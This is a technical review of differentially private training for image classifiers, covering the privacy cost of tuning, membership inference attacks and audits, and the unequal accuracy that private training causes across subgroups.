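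Papernot and Steinke avoid this growth by drawing the number of runs at random. A poor result may then just mean that there was only one run, so it reveals much less. If δ = 0, the total privacy loss is at most 2ε for one suitable distribution and 3ε for another, even when the average number of runs is large.

For DP-SGD with a fixed number of runs, Ponomareva and colleagues suggest counting the tuning runs as extra passes through the data. Mokhtari and colleagues searched over five clipping norms, and combining these with four choices of normalisation would already take 20 runs. By the total-noise rule, 20 runs at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵ have a total ε of about 16. CheXpert and EyePACS are open to researchers, so tuning on them does little harm. A hospital that tuned the same way on its own scans would have a much weaker guarantee than it stated.

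The true leakage may be smaller than these bounds. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked tuning procedures that used a random number of runs. For single-run ε budgets of 1, 2 and 4, the general theory limits the total ε to 1.86, 3.59 and 6.79. With normal training data and the best model selected as usual, their attacks never showed more leakage than one run allows. With an otherwise empty dataset and a selection rule controlled by the attacker, they measured an ε of at least 1.19, 2.36 and 4.68. Tuning can therefore break a guarantee that covers only one run, although the attack that showed this is far from realistic.

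Two other approaches reduce the privacy loss from tuning. In *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, Koskela and Kulkarni (2023) tune on a random subset of the private data and extrapolate the best settings to the full set. In *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) convert the images into CLIP features and privately fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to them. They can then train on artificial features drawn from the mixture as often as they like, because everything after the fit is post-processing. The second approach relies on a pre-trained encoder, so the objections to public data apply to it too.

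### What a fair comparison has to state

Mokhtari and colleagues ask researchers to report the privacy accountant and to compare results only when they use the same public data: none, ImageNet, the web collection LAION-2B, or any data. When any public data is allowed, they also want the score of the best model that has seen no private images, since training on private images is only useful if it beats that score. Bao and Bindschaedler found that the methods that fell short on new data often came from papers with a single run, few test tasks or no ablation. A comparison should also state how many tuning runs each method had and give ε with and without them. Otherwise a method with more settings gets more chances at a lucky result, and readers can't see the extra privacy loss.

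*Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) compares private X-ray classifiers, trained without augmentation, to non-private ones trained on flipped and slightly rotated images. The difference between them therefore reflects both augmentation and privacy.

Papers need to specify the labels and test images as well as the dataset, because reported results on the same dataset can differ considerably. On CheXpert, the best non-private AUC is 83.5 for Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, 87.6 for Mokhtari and colleagues' Wide-ResNet and 90.0 for Berrada and colleagues. Papers also need to say whether ε applies per image or per patient. CheXpert has about 3.5 X-rays per patient, so if δ is ignored, ε = 3 per image becomes roughly 10 for the average patient.

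## Do the techniques change how much a model reveals about its training images?

With differential privacy, the accuracy techniques seem to have little effect on how easily an attacker can recognise training images. Hassanpour and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 networks after adding each technique, and at ε = 8 the attack AUC stayed between 0.53 and 0.56, where guessing would give 0.5. Without differential privacy, it rose from 0.55 to 0.65. But their attacks were weak, and they measured only an average over all images. They also report an AUC of 0.82 for a private model trained on skewed data and conclude, very probably wrongly, that skewed data undermine differential privacy.

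### How the attacks work

A membership inference attack scores each image and classifies it as a member of the training set if the score is high enough. Hassanpour and colleagues used four attacks from TensorFlow Privacy, Google's library for private training. All four use only the class probabilities the model outputs for an image.

The confidence threshold attack uses the largest class probability, because models tend to be more confident about images they have trained on. The entropy threshold attack uses −Σ p·ln p over all classes, which is low when one class has most of the probability. An image with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of 0.11, while one with 60%, 30% and 10% has an entropy of 0.90, so the attacker would guess that the first image was in the training set.

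The other two attacks need a shadow model, a substitute that the attacker trains on images of their own. The attacker knows which images the shadow model was trained on, so they can train a classifier to tell its outputs for members from its outputs for non-members, and then apply that classifier to the real model. Hassanpour and colleagues tried a small neural network and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) as the classifier. They report the AUC for the neural network, which did best almost everywhere.

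All four attacks have trouble with easy images. A clear photograph of a ship may get 99% confidence whether or not the model has seen it. The likelihood-ratio attack deals with this by treating each image separately. The attacker trains many models with the image and many without it, and records each model's loss on that image. The attacker then fits a distribution to each set of losses and checks which one better explains the target model's loss. If an odd picture of a cat has a loss near 0.4 when it is in the training set and near 1.5 when it isn't, a loss of 0.5 is strong evidence of membership. If the ship's loss is 0.02 in both cases, the attacker can't use it to tell whether the ship was in the training set. When the attacker knows both distributions exactly, no other test on the loss catches more members at the same rate of false alarms. However, the attack needs many extra training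 runs.

### How an average hides a few exposed images

An attack that identifies 500 of 50,000 training images with certainty and can only guess about the rest would have an AUC of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. That looks harmless because guessing alone gives 0.5, yet 500 people may have lost their privacy completely. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate reveals the leak. If the attacker allows false alarms on 0.1% of non-members, the attack catches about 1.1% of members, eleven times as many as guessing would.

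In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) tested HAMP, a defence that does not use differential privacy. HAMP trains a model to be less confident, then replaces its probabilities with uninformative ones that keep only the order of the classes. Confidence and entropy then reveal almost nothing about membership, but an attack by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr needs only the predicted label. It gives the model 18 versions of an image, flipped or not and shifted by up to four pixels, and records which versions receive the same label as in the training set. On deliberately mislabelled images, the attack identified 28.5% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members.

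Researchers use the same flips and shifts to augment CIFAR-10, so augmentation doesn't necessarily hide an image from an attacker, who can make the same copies. Hassanpour and colleagues found no consistent effect in their non-private networks. Adding augmentation multiplicity alone left the CIFAR-10 AUC at 0.55, and adding it after three other techniques lowered it from 0.67 to 0.63. They report no true-positive rates at low false-positive rates for any technique, so a few images could be badly exposed without this showing in their results.

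### The highest AUC that differential privacy allows

Take one image and an attack that decides whether it was in the training set. Let t be the chance that the attack answers "member" when it was, and f the chance that it answers "member" when it wasn't. If δ is zero, differential privacy requires

t ≤ e^ε · f and 1 − f ≤ e^ε · (1 − t).

The second limit comes from applying the definition to the answer "non-member". Both limits hold with equality at f = 1/(1 + e^ε) and t = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The highest possible ROC curve runs in a straight line from (0, 0) to that point and in another to (1, 1). The area under it is

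AUC ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

which is 0.73 at ε = 1 and 0.9997 at ε = 8. With δ, the ceiling becomes 1 − (1 − δ)²/(1 + e^ε). For δ = 10⁻⁵ this raises it by less than 0.00001.

Most studies measure a slightly different AUC. They train one model and compare images inside and outside its training set, so AUC is the chance that a random member x scores above a random non-member y. If the model had trained without x, neither image would be a member, so y would score higher half the time. Adding x to the training set can lower the chance that y scores higher by a factor of at most e^ε, so this AUC can't exceed 1 − e^(−ε)/2, which is 0.82 at ε = 1.

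Both ceilings are generous because they use only ε. The settings of a training run give a sharper estimate. Over T steps with sampling rate q and noise multiplier σ, one image can shift the summed gradients by about d = q√T/σ standard deviations of the noise. The best possible attack then has to separate two normal distributions whose means are d apart, and its AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The run columns below apply this to the settings that De and colleagues published for WRN-16-4 with batches of 4,096:

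| ε | AUC ceiling from ε alone | AUC ceiling for the run | Members caught at 0.1% false alarms, from ε alone | The same, for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.27% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.74% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.83 | 99.97% | 4.2% |

The estimates for the run are approximate because they treat the whole run as one release of Gaussian noise and assume that batches are sampled randomly. Even so, they put much tighter limits on an attacker than one would expect from ε = 8. An attacker who sees every noisy gradient and knows all the other images could reach an AUC of about 0.83, and one who sees only the finished model's outputs should do much worse.

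### What happened as the techniques were added

Hassanpour and colleagues attacked the networks of their ablation at every stage, with and without privacy. The private models have ε = 8:

| Technique added | CIFAR-10, private | CIFAR-10, non-private | CIFAR-100, private | CIFAR-100, non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Group normalisation | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
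| Tuned batch size | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Weight standardisation | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Augmentation multiplicity | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Parameter averaging | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Private accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 32 points over these stages, while the AUC fell by 0.02, which is too little to credit to any technique. The study reports results for a non-private network with group normalisation on the skewed version of CIFAR-10 in two tables. The accuracy is the same in both, but the AUC is 0.83 in one and 0.85 in the other. An error of 0.02 would account for most of the variation among the private models.

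The jump from 0.54 to 0.67 in the non-private CIFAR-10 column is too large for that explanation. It came with weight standardisation, which raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. Hassanpour and colleagues interpret the jump as a trade-off between accuracy and privacy. But weight standardisation alone raised the baseline's AUC only from 0.55 to 0.58, and on CIFAR-100 the largest rise came with the batch size instead. Something in that combination of settings probably made the network's confidence reveal more about its training images, and weight standardisation may not be the main cause.

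Leakage didn't track the generalisation gap either. Adding all six techniques to the non-private CIFAR-10 network shrank its reported gap from 1.39 points to 0.26 but raised the attack's AUC by 0.10. This is possible because the gap depends only on whether answers are right, while the attack uses the model's confidence. A network can label members and non-members equally well but be more confident about the members, so a smaller gap is not evidence of better privacy.

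The generalisation gaps and attack AUCs for private CIFAR-100 are inconsistent. The simplest possible attack classifies an image as a member if the model labels it correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.5 plus half the generalisation gap. The private baseline has a gap of 18.32 points, so this attack should reach 0.59, yet the best of the four attacks reached only 0.57. The simple attack would also have beaten all four at each of the next four stages. Either the gaps are too large or the attacks missed easily found information. In both cases, the AUCs in the table are better read as lower limits on the leakage than as measurements of it.

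### One image, memorised early

Hassanpour and colleagues tested whether early stopping prevents memorisation as well as overfitting. They tracked one photograph of an aeroplane, to which the attack gave a high probability of membership, through four training runs, with and without privacy and with and without the techniques. The attack identified it as a training image well before early stopping would have ended training, and so before overfitting began.

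They conclude that good generalisation doesn't protect every image, which agrees with the earlier work they cite on image classifiers and language models. This is to be expected, since overfitting is measured as an average over the dataset, and a model can memorise individual images even when that average is low.

Their own evidence for it is thin, though. They define memorisation as a large change in the model's prediction for an image when that image is left out of training, but they tracked only the attack's confidence. They also chose the aeroplane because that confidence was high, and among 50,000 images, some will get high scores by luck or because they are easy to classify. To show that the network had memorised the aeroplane, they would have to train the network repeatedly with and without that image, as in a likelihood-ratio attack.

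### Does skewed training data defeat differential privacy?

The private models did far worse on CIFAR-10S, where 95% of the training images in each class are of one type, either colour or grey. At ε = 8, the AUC was 0.85 for the private baseline and 0.82 with all the techniques, while the non-private network scored 0.85 in both cases. (The paper's text reports the drop for the private model as 0.08, but its table shows 0.03.) Hassanpour and colleagues write that skewed data "highly compromised" the protection and call this a significant limitation of current methods.

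The privacy guarantee holds for every dataset, so skewed data can't weaken it. An AUC of 0.82 doesn't contradict the theory either, because it is below the ceiling of 0.9997 for ε = 8. But these runs used the same batch size and σ as those of De and colleagues, and the ceiling for those settings is about 0.83. To reach 0.82, the attack would have to come close to that ceiling on an average image, using only class probabilities.

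The unusual images cannot account for it either. Only 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images, have the less common colouring for their class. Even if the network memorised these well enough for the attack to catch every one, and leaked as much about the rest as it did on ordinary CIFAR-10, the AUC would be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.57.

A more likely explanation is that the members and non-members differed in their mix of colour and grey images. Hassanpour and colleagues don't say which images served as non-members, so this is an inference from the dataset's design. The only test images they describe for CIFAR-10S are a colour copy and a grey copy of the ordinary test set, which together make every class half colour and half grey. If ships belong to a class whose training images are mostly in colour, a grey ship would be much more common among non-members than among members.

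An attacker could exploit this without any model. They would call an image a member if its colouring is the usual one for its class, which is true of 95% of members and 50% of non-members. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

0.95 × 0.5 + ½ · (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.725.

With the milder skew of 75% to 25%, the AUC would be 0.625. If the non-members came from only one of the two test copies, say the grey one, every colour image would be a member, and colour and class together would give an AUC of 0.86 for the stronger skew. All the AUCs reported for CIFAR-10S, for both private and non-private models, lie between 0.81 and 0.86.

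This explanation also has problems. The attack can detect colour only through the model's outputs, and the baseline networks assigned labels almost evenly across colour and grey images, although their full probabilities may reveal more. On CIFAR-100S, where the predictions depended more on colour, the AUC was lower, at 0.65 to 0.68 for the private models. Researchers could settle the matter by holding back some images from the skewed training set, training on the rest, and using the held-back images as non-members.

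The results at ε = 1 provide another check, though Hassanpour and colleagues plot them without printing the numbers. They write that private models trained on the skewed data leaked more than the non-private model trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, whose AUC was 0.65. If that applies at ε = 1, as they seem to mean, the AUC there is above 0.65. It could still be below the 0.73 ceiling, but it is well above the 0.57 that their batch size and σ allow, and genuine leakage couldn't produce it unless the privacy guarantee had failed. A value above 0.82 would be impossible under the stated ε even by the most generous calculation.

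The experiment with celebrity portraits avoids the artificial change in colour between training and test images. With the techniques applied, the AUC for attributes at least 80% skewed towards one sex was 0.65 without differential privacy and 0.55 at ε = 8. The averages over all attributes were 0.59 and 0.53. More skewed attributes leaked more, but differential privacy reduced the leakage in both groups. The techniques lowered the average AUC slightly, from 0.54 to 0.53 with differential privacy and from 0.62 to 0.59 without it.

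### Clipping alone defeats weak attacks

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DPMLBench*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with twelve private methods, none of which uses augmentation multiplicity or weight averaging. Across three of their network designs and values of ε from 0.2 to 1,000, the AUC of the attack on model outputs was never above 0.57. They also trained networks with clipping but no noise, which gives no differential privacy guarantee:

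| Network | No privacy | Clipping only | DP-SGD, ε = 1,000 | DP-SGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| ResNet | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| InceptionNet | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| VGG | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Clipping removed most of the measured leakage, at a loss of 4 to 12 points of accuracy. Wei and colleagues suspect that it works by reducing overfitting, since no single image can pull the weights far in one step. (The VGG result at ε = 8 means little, because that network was only 10% accurate and had learned practically nothing.)

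The table reflects the attack as much as the defence. A guarantee with ε = 1,000 is worthless, but the attack's results were almost the same as at ε = 8. Hassanpour and colleagues found AUCs in the same range, 0.53 to 0.56, for their private CIFAR-10 models. These AUCs show that simple attacks fail on average against models trained with clipping, but they would probably be much the same if a technique had doubled the true ε.

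### Auditing the worst case

A privacy audit looks for the worst leak it can find instead of the average. As in the audits of shuffled training, the auditor trains many models with and without a test image, called a canary, and turns an attack's true-positive and false-positive rates into a lower bound on the real ε:

ε ≥ ln((t − δ) / f).

For example, if an attack detects the canary 20% of the time with a 1% false-positive rate, ε must be at least 3.0, assuming δ is negligible. An audit can expose a broken guarantee, but passing one doesn't prove that the guarantee holds, because a better attack might find more leakage.

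De and colleagues audited their own code this way. They used a small network and handwritten digits instead of CIFAR-10, so that they could afford a million models for each setting. In a preliminary round they compared possible canaries, and a blank image consistently gave itself away more than random noise or a mislabelled digit. They then trained 500,000 models with it and 500,000 without. The first 10,000 of each set the threshold, and the others gave the bounds, which hold with 99.9% confidence:

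| Stated ε | Lower bound, 60,000 images | AUC, 60,000 images | Lower bound, 100 images | AUC, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 0.62 | 2.46 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 2.15 | 0.72 | 4.33 | 0.91 |

No bound exceeded the stated ε. The bounds for 100 images are much closer to it, probably because fewer other images obscure the canary's effect. With a full-size dataset, a canary chosen to be easy to detect and a million models, the attack reached an AUC of 0.72 at ε = 8. This makes it hard to believe the CIFAR-10S result, in which a simpler attack reached 0.82 on average images.

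De and colleagues left out augmentation multiplicity to save time, except in one extra run at ε = 1 with 100 images. In that run, using 16 copies of each image left the lower bound almost unchanged. But this was a poor test if the canary was again the blank image. A blank image is still blank after it is flipped or shifted, so all 16 copies would have practically the same gradient, and averaging them would change nothing.

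Modi and colleagues also used a blank canary. They audited a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without four augmented copies per image, using 200 models on each side. At stated ε values of 6, 8 and 10, one estimate of the lower bound was 0.48, 0.57 and 0.57 without the copies, and 0.03, 0.60 and 0.00 with them. When they set the threshold on half of the models and measured on the other half, that estimate was zero in all six cases. The earlier audit that varied the number of copies also found no clear trend. These experiments give no evidence that augmentation multiplicity increases leakage, but an audit with an ordinary or mislabelled photograph as the canary would be more informative.

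Steinke and colleagues come closest to auditing the full recipe. They followed De and colleagues' set-up on CIFAR-10, reaching 79% accuracy at ε = 8, and trained 512 models with a planted canary and 512 without. Their attacker saw only the final model. The measured ε stayed below the estimate from their linear-loss heuristic, which is lower than the standard ε. Image canaries were easier to detect than gradient canaries, whereas earlier audits had found the opposite when the attacker could see every training step. In a language-model test, three runs with standard ε values of 8, 14 and 26 had measured values of 2.1, 2.1 and 2.0. Either the standard analysis greatly overstates the leakage to attackers who see only the final model, or the best attacks on such models have not yet been found.

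### How far to trust a low audited ε

The number of models limits how much leakage an audit can detect. With 200 models on each side, the smallest false-positive rate above zero is 1 in 200, so the formula gives at most ln 200, or about 5.3, even for a perfect attack. Correcting for random error lowers this maximum further.

Many auditors therefore use two shortcuts, which Modi and colleagues examine. One is to choose the best threshold and measure its success on the same models, so luck can inflate the result. The other is to assume that the trade-off between false positives and false negatives has the shape that pure Gaussian noise would produce, and to extrapolate from one point on it. Modi and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail when batches are sampled randomly, and also when the attacker sees only the final model.

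Audit results depend heavily on the statistical method. For a digit classifier with a stated ε of 10, the same 400 models gave a lower bound on ε of 3.71 with both shortcuts, 1.58 after holding out half of the models, and 0.18 without either shortcut. Audited values from different papers can't be compared unless the papers used the same statistical method.

Modi and colleagues propose treating the audited ε, as well as the proved one, as a target for training. Their method scores each training image by the largest entry in its gradient and, after each pass through the data, drops the five highest-scoring images in each class. In their CIFAR-10 runs, this removed a tenth of the images in total. An image's score depends only on that image and the private model, so two datasets that differ in one image still differ in at most one after filtering. The proved ε is therefore the same as for DP-SGD.

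At a proved ε of 10, the filter lowered the audited ε on CIFAR-10 from 2.93 to 0 for the most detectable canary and from 0.47 to 0 for a mislabelled image, while accuracy fell by less than a point. The audited ε fell mainly because the filter detected the canaries as unusual and removed them. This protects outliers, which are usually the images most at risk, but it is little evidence of protection for images that leak without having a large gradient.

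An attacker who can plant gradients directly can also use the filter to increase leakage. Modi and colleagues planted two groups of gradients that cancelled each other out. The filter removed only one group, so the other was no longer cancelled, and the audited ε for the whole group rose from 4.43 to 27.26. They could not reproduce this with planted images, which are the more realistic threat.

Removing exposed images can also leave others exposed. Hassanpour and colleagues removed the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that their attack identified most confidently, retrained, and repeated this twice. The attack's AUC stayed the same or fell slightly, so the attack could still identify other images after each round. Modi and colleagues looked for the same effect on handwritten digits and found no remaining image that leaked as much as the canary had before filtering.

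## Does private training itself treat subgroups unequally?

Private training often lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others. The difference is largest when a group is very rare or the private model is poor overall, but it was close to zero on average in some accurate medical classifiers. Any test of whether augmentation or weight averaging adds bias has to compare the results with the difference that private training already causes.

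### Why clipping costs rare groups more

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed the effect with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. An ordinary network recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. A private network with ε = 6.23 recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

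Their explanation is that rare groups produce longer gradients. A network soon learns the common digits, and their gradients shrink. A batch of 256 contains only two or three 8s, so the network keeps getting them wrong and their gradients stay long. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient was below 3 for the common digits and 12 for the 8s. Clipping therefore removes much more of the 8s' influence.

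Suppose a batch has 90 majority images with gradients of length 1, all pointing the same way, and 10 minority images with gradients of length 4, all pointing in a second direction at right angles to the first. Without clipping, the majority contributes 90 to the sum and the minority 40. Clipping at C = 1 leaves the majority's contribution at 90 but cuts the minority's to 10. If σ = 3, the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of 3, so the majority's signal is 30 times the noise and the minority's only 3.3 times.

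Most of the accuracy loss comes from combining clipping and noise. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov clipped the gradients without adding noise, accuracy on the 8s fell only from 97% to 93%. Adding noise as well lowered it by another 16 points.

The same pattern appeared in photographs of faces. When a network was trained to tell men from women using 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, private training lowered accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces.

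Rarity alone doesn't determine which group loses more accuracy, however. A rare group that is easy to learn has small gradients, which clipping doesn't change. Reptiles were fairly rare in a set of wildlife photographs, yet the private model classified them well. In one test, Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, found that accuracy fell 68 points for an underrepresented class and 7 for the others. But on two tabular datasets, Adult and Dutch, the minority group didn't always lose more. In one comparison, men lost more accuracy than women, although the non-private model was less accurate for women.

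### Direction, curvature and the decision boundary

Clipping changes both the length and direction of the summed gradient. In the example, the unclipped sum points 24 degrees away from the majority's direction, and the clipped sum only 6 degrees. A higher learning rate can make up for the shorter length but not for the change in direction.

Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, tested the errors in gradient direction and length separately on MNIST, again with few 8s and without noise. One network took steps in the true gradient's direction but with the clipped gradient's length, and its accuracy was 99.0% on the 2s and 93.5% on the 8s. Another took steps in the clipped gradient's direction but with the true gradient's length, and its accuracy was 96.8% on the 2s and 84.1% on the 8s. They conclude that the error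 in direction is the main cause of the disparity. The test may exaggerate the importance of this error, because real DP-SGD takes shorter steps in the wrong direction than the second network did.

Noise can also affect groups unequally, even though every weight receives the same amount. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021) split a group's expected loss after one step into separate terms for clipping and noise. If one step's noise has variance u² in each weight, it raises the expected loss of group a by about

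½u² · Tr(Hₐ),

where Hₐ is the Hessian of the group's average loss and Tr(Hₐ) is the sum of its curvatures over all directions.

This explains why distance from the decision boundary matters. The boundary is the set of inputs on which the classifier is undecided between two classes. In logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, an example x with predicted probability p has a total curvature of p(1 − p)‖x‖². The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the same noise does about 25 times as much harm to an example at p = 0.5 as to one at p = 0.99. A group with many borderline examples is therefore harmed more. So is a group with large inputs, such as bright images, because large inputs increase both the curvature and the gradient lengths. Some of this theory assumes a convex loss, but Tran and colleagues also checked their conclusions on neural networks.

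### Can tuning remove the disparity?

Many of these studies trained private models with settings chosen for non-private ones. De Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) argued that these settings, rather than private training itself, were the problem, and that a private model tuned for its own performance need not be less fair. Demelius and colleagues tested this claim at ε = 5 on four tabular and two image datasets.

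For each dataset they compared three models. The first was an ordinary network with its best settings. The second was a private network that reused those settings, except that they picked the best of three clipping norms. The third was a private network with its own tuned learning rate, batch size, number of passes, activation function, optimiser and clipping norm. To tune it, they tried 384 combinations on the three smaller tabular datasets and 150 random ones on the others, with five runs each.

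The groups are men and women in Adult (predicting income), LSAC (bar exam results) and Compas (re-arrest). In ACSEmployment they are people with and without difficulty seeing, and in CelebA, where the task is to tell men from women, faces with and without glasses. For MNIST, the comparison is between 2s and 8s after removing about 90% of the 8s. These are the gaps between groups, in percentage points:

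| Dataset | Accuracy gap, non-private | Private, reused settings | Private, tuned | AUC gap, non-private | Private, reused settings | Private, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| LSAC | 2.0 | 2.2 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Compas | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| ACSEmployment | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| CelebA | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
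| MNIST | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

(The 9.2 for LSAC is probably a misprint, since the paper's significance test counts tuning as an improvement there.)

Tuning didn't reduce the accuracy gap on either image dataset, although it raised overall accuracy from 93.8% to 94.4% on CelebA and from 89.8% to 91.9% on MNIST. It did remove the gap on Compas, but the private model with reused settings had hardly learned anything there. Its accuracy was 54.6%, while always predicting "no re-arrest" would score about 52%. That constant prediction would be right for about 61% of the women and 50% of the men, a difference almost the same as the untuned model's gap of 11.5 points.

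The answer also depends on the metric. On Adult, private training with reused settings significantly widened the accuracy gap but not the AUC gap. On ACSEmployment, it significantly widened the AUC gap but not the accuracy gap. The metrics can disagree because AUC depends only on how a model ranks people within a group, while accuracy depends on a cut-off that all groups share. Suppose a model gives two positive cases in one group scores of 0.7 and 0.6, and two negative cases 0.4 and 0.3. If private training lowers all four scores by 0.25, the AUC remains perfect, but every score falls below the cut-off of 0.5 and accuracy drops to 50%.

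De Oliveira and colleagues measured AUC rather than accuracy. When Demelius and colleagues reanalysed those results, only two of the five datasets had a significantly larger AUC gap before tuning. Tuning removed the gap on one of the two but not the other, which is weak evidence for a general claim.

Setting aside the privacy loss, tuning the private model directly is better than reusing settings. Across all combinations, more accurate private models mostly had smaller gaps between subgroups, and those of similar accuracy had similar gaps. Reused settings gave much less predictable results.

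The study's main comparison of private and non-private models uses about 80 significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so about four could come out positive by chance. Its image networks also had only two convolutional layers and trained with batches of at most 512, far from the recipe of De and colleagues. Some of the disparity may therefore come from poor private models.

### Accurate medical classifiers

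Berrada and colleagues looked for disparities in much better private models. They fine-tuned their pre-trained network on the 377,000 X-rays in MIMIC-CXR and reached an AUC of 79.5 at ε = 8, compared with 81.1 without privacy. They grouped patients by sex, age, race and insurance type, and by sex combined with age or race. For each group, they subtracted its AUC from the AUC for all patients and averaged the result over 20 training runs.

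The private and non-private models had similar gaps. The average difference between them was close to zero for groups of all sizes, though it varied more for small groups. The results were similar on CheXpert, where only age and sex were available. The paper concludes that accurate private models need not increase disparities.

Their results for the worst-off groups are less reassuring. On MIMIC-CXR, the largest gap within each type of group grew as privacy became stricter, from ε = 8 to ε = 0.5. The private models had smaller maximum gaps than the non-private ones for age and insurance, but larger ones for race and sex. Berrada and colleagues plot these gaps but don't give the numbers.

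An equal AUC also doesn't guarantee equally accurate diagnosis. Earlier studies they cite found that ordinary X-ray classifiers miss disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Such errors depend on the cut-off, as in the example with four scores. AUC is a reasonable way to separate the effect of training from the choice of cut-off, but a hospital would have to check both.

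They also trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, treating each class as a group. A private network with 81% accuracy at ε = 8 had larger differences between classes than a non-private one with 93%. But when they stopped non-private training at about 80% accuracy, the worst class did about equally badly in both networks. This suggests that the extra disparity came from lower overall accuracy rather than from a specific effect of clipping or noise. Someone choosing between the private model and a fully trained non-private one would still see larger differences between classes in the private model.

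The result changed when a class became very rare. With half or a quarter of the cat images, the private network did about as well on cats as a non-private network of similar overall accuracy. With a tenth, or about 500 images, it never predicted "cat", although its overall accuracy was around 75%. The private network also fell behind on cars, which are easier to recognise, with a tenth of the car images, but not with a quarter or half.

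Single runs don't reliably show differences in accuracy between classes. Berrada and colleagues trained 50 networks at each ε and found that accuracy on each class varied so much between runs that it was unclear which class was worst. In some runs the network recognised only about 45% of the cats. Non-private networks of the same accuracy varied much less. Averaging the weights made the measurements steadier.

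### Changing how gradients are clipped

Raising the clipping norm until it no longer clips the minority's gradients increases the minority's influence on the direction of the step, but doesn't make its signal stronger relative to the noise. In the example with 90 majority and 10 minority images, C = 4 restores the true contributions of 90 and 40, but the noise in each direction rises from 3 to 12. The minority's signal therefore stays at 3.3 times the noise, while the majority's falls from 30 times to 7.5.

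DPSGD-Global-Adapt, the method of Esipova and colleagues, instead multiplies all the gradients by the same factor, small enough to bring them below the limit, which it adapts during training. This preserves their relative lengths and so the direction of their sum. In the example the factor is ¼, which gives contributions of 22.5 and 10 with noise of 3, the same ratios as with C = 4. As long as no gradient exceeds the limit, the method is therefore equivalent to a higher clipping norm with a lower learning rate. It also doesn't require group labels.

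Esipova and colleagues found that it raised accuracy and narrowed the accuracy gap on four datasets, but they used fixed settings. When Demelius and colleagues varied the settings, the benefit was inconsistent. On MNIST, it didn't significantly change the accuracy gap with reused settings, but after tuning, it cut the gap from 36.3 to 25.6 points, compared with 8.8 without privacy. On CelebA, the tuned gap fell from 9.3 to 8.0, compared with 5.4 without privacy. On Compas and ACSEmployment, it didn't significantly change the gap.

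Their summary may be slightly too pessimistic. Their reported means and standard deviations imply that the tuned method also significantly reduced the accuracy gap on Adult and the AUC gap on CelebA, but the summary marks neither as an improvement. They also report that choosing the clipping norm alone doesn't reliably remove the disparity, but they tried only 0.01, 0.1 and 1, all far below the gradient length of 12 that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured for rare digits. A larger norm might still help.

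Other methods use the group labels. Xu, Du and Wu give each group its own clipping norm, and Tran and colleagues add fairness constraints to the training objective. With separate norms, the noise must be scaled to the largest one, because the added image could come from any group. Repeating the rare images, a common remedy in ordinary training, weakens the privacy guarantee in the same way that saving augmented copies as extra examples does.

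### Do some groups leak more than others?

Differential privacy sets the same upper limit on leakage for every image, but actual leakage can be further below that limit for some groups than for others. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, used likelihood-ratio and loss-threshold attacks on subgroups of six tabular datasets and one synthetic one. Without differential privacy, the smallest groups were the easiest to attack. In a simplified model, they show that one example's effect on its own prediction is proportional to 1/n for a group of n examples. One person supplies 5% of the training data for a group of 20, but 0.05% for a group of 2,000.

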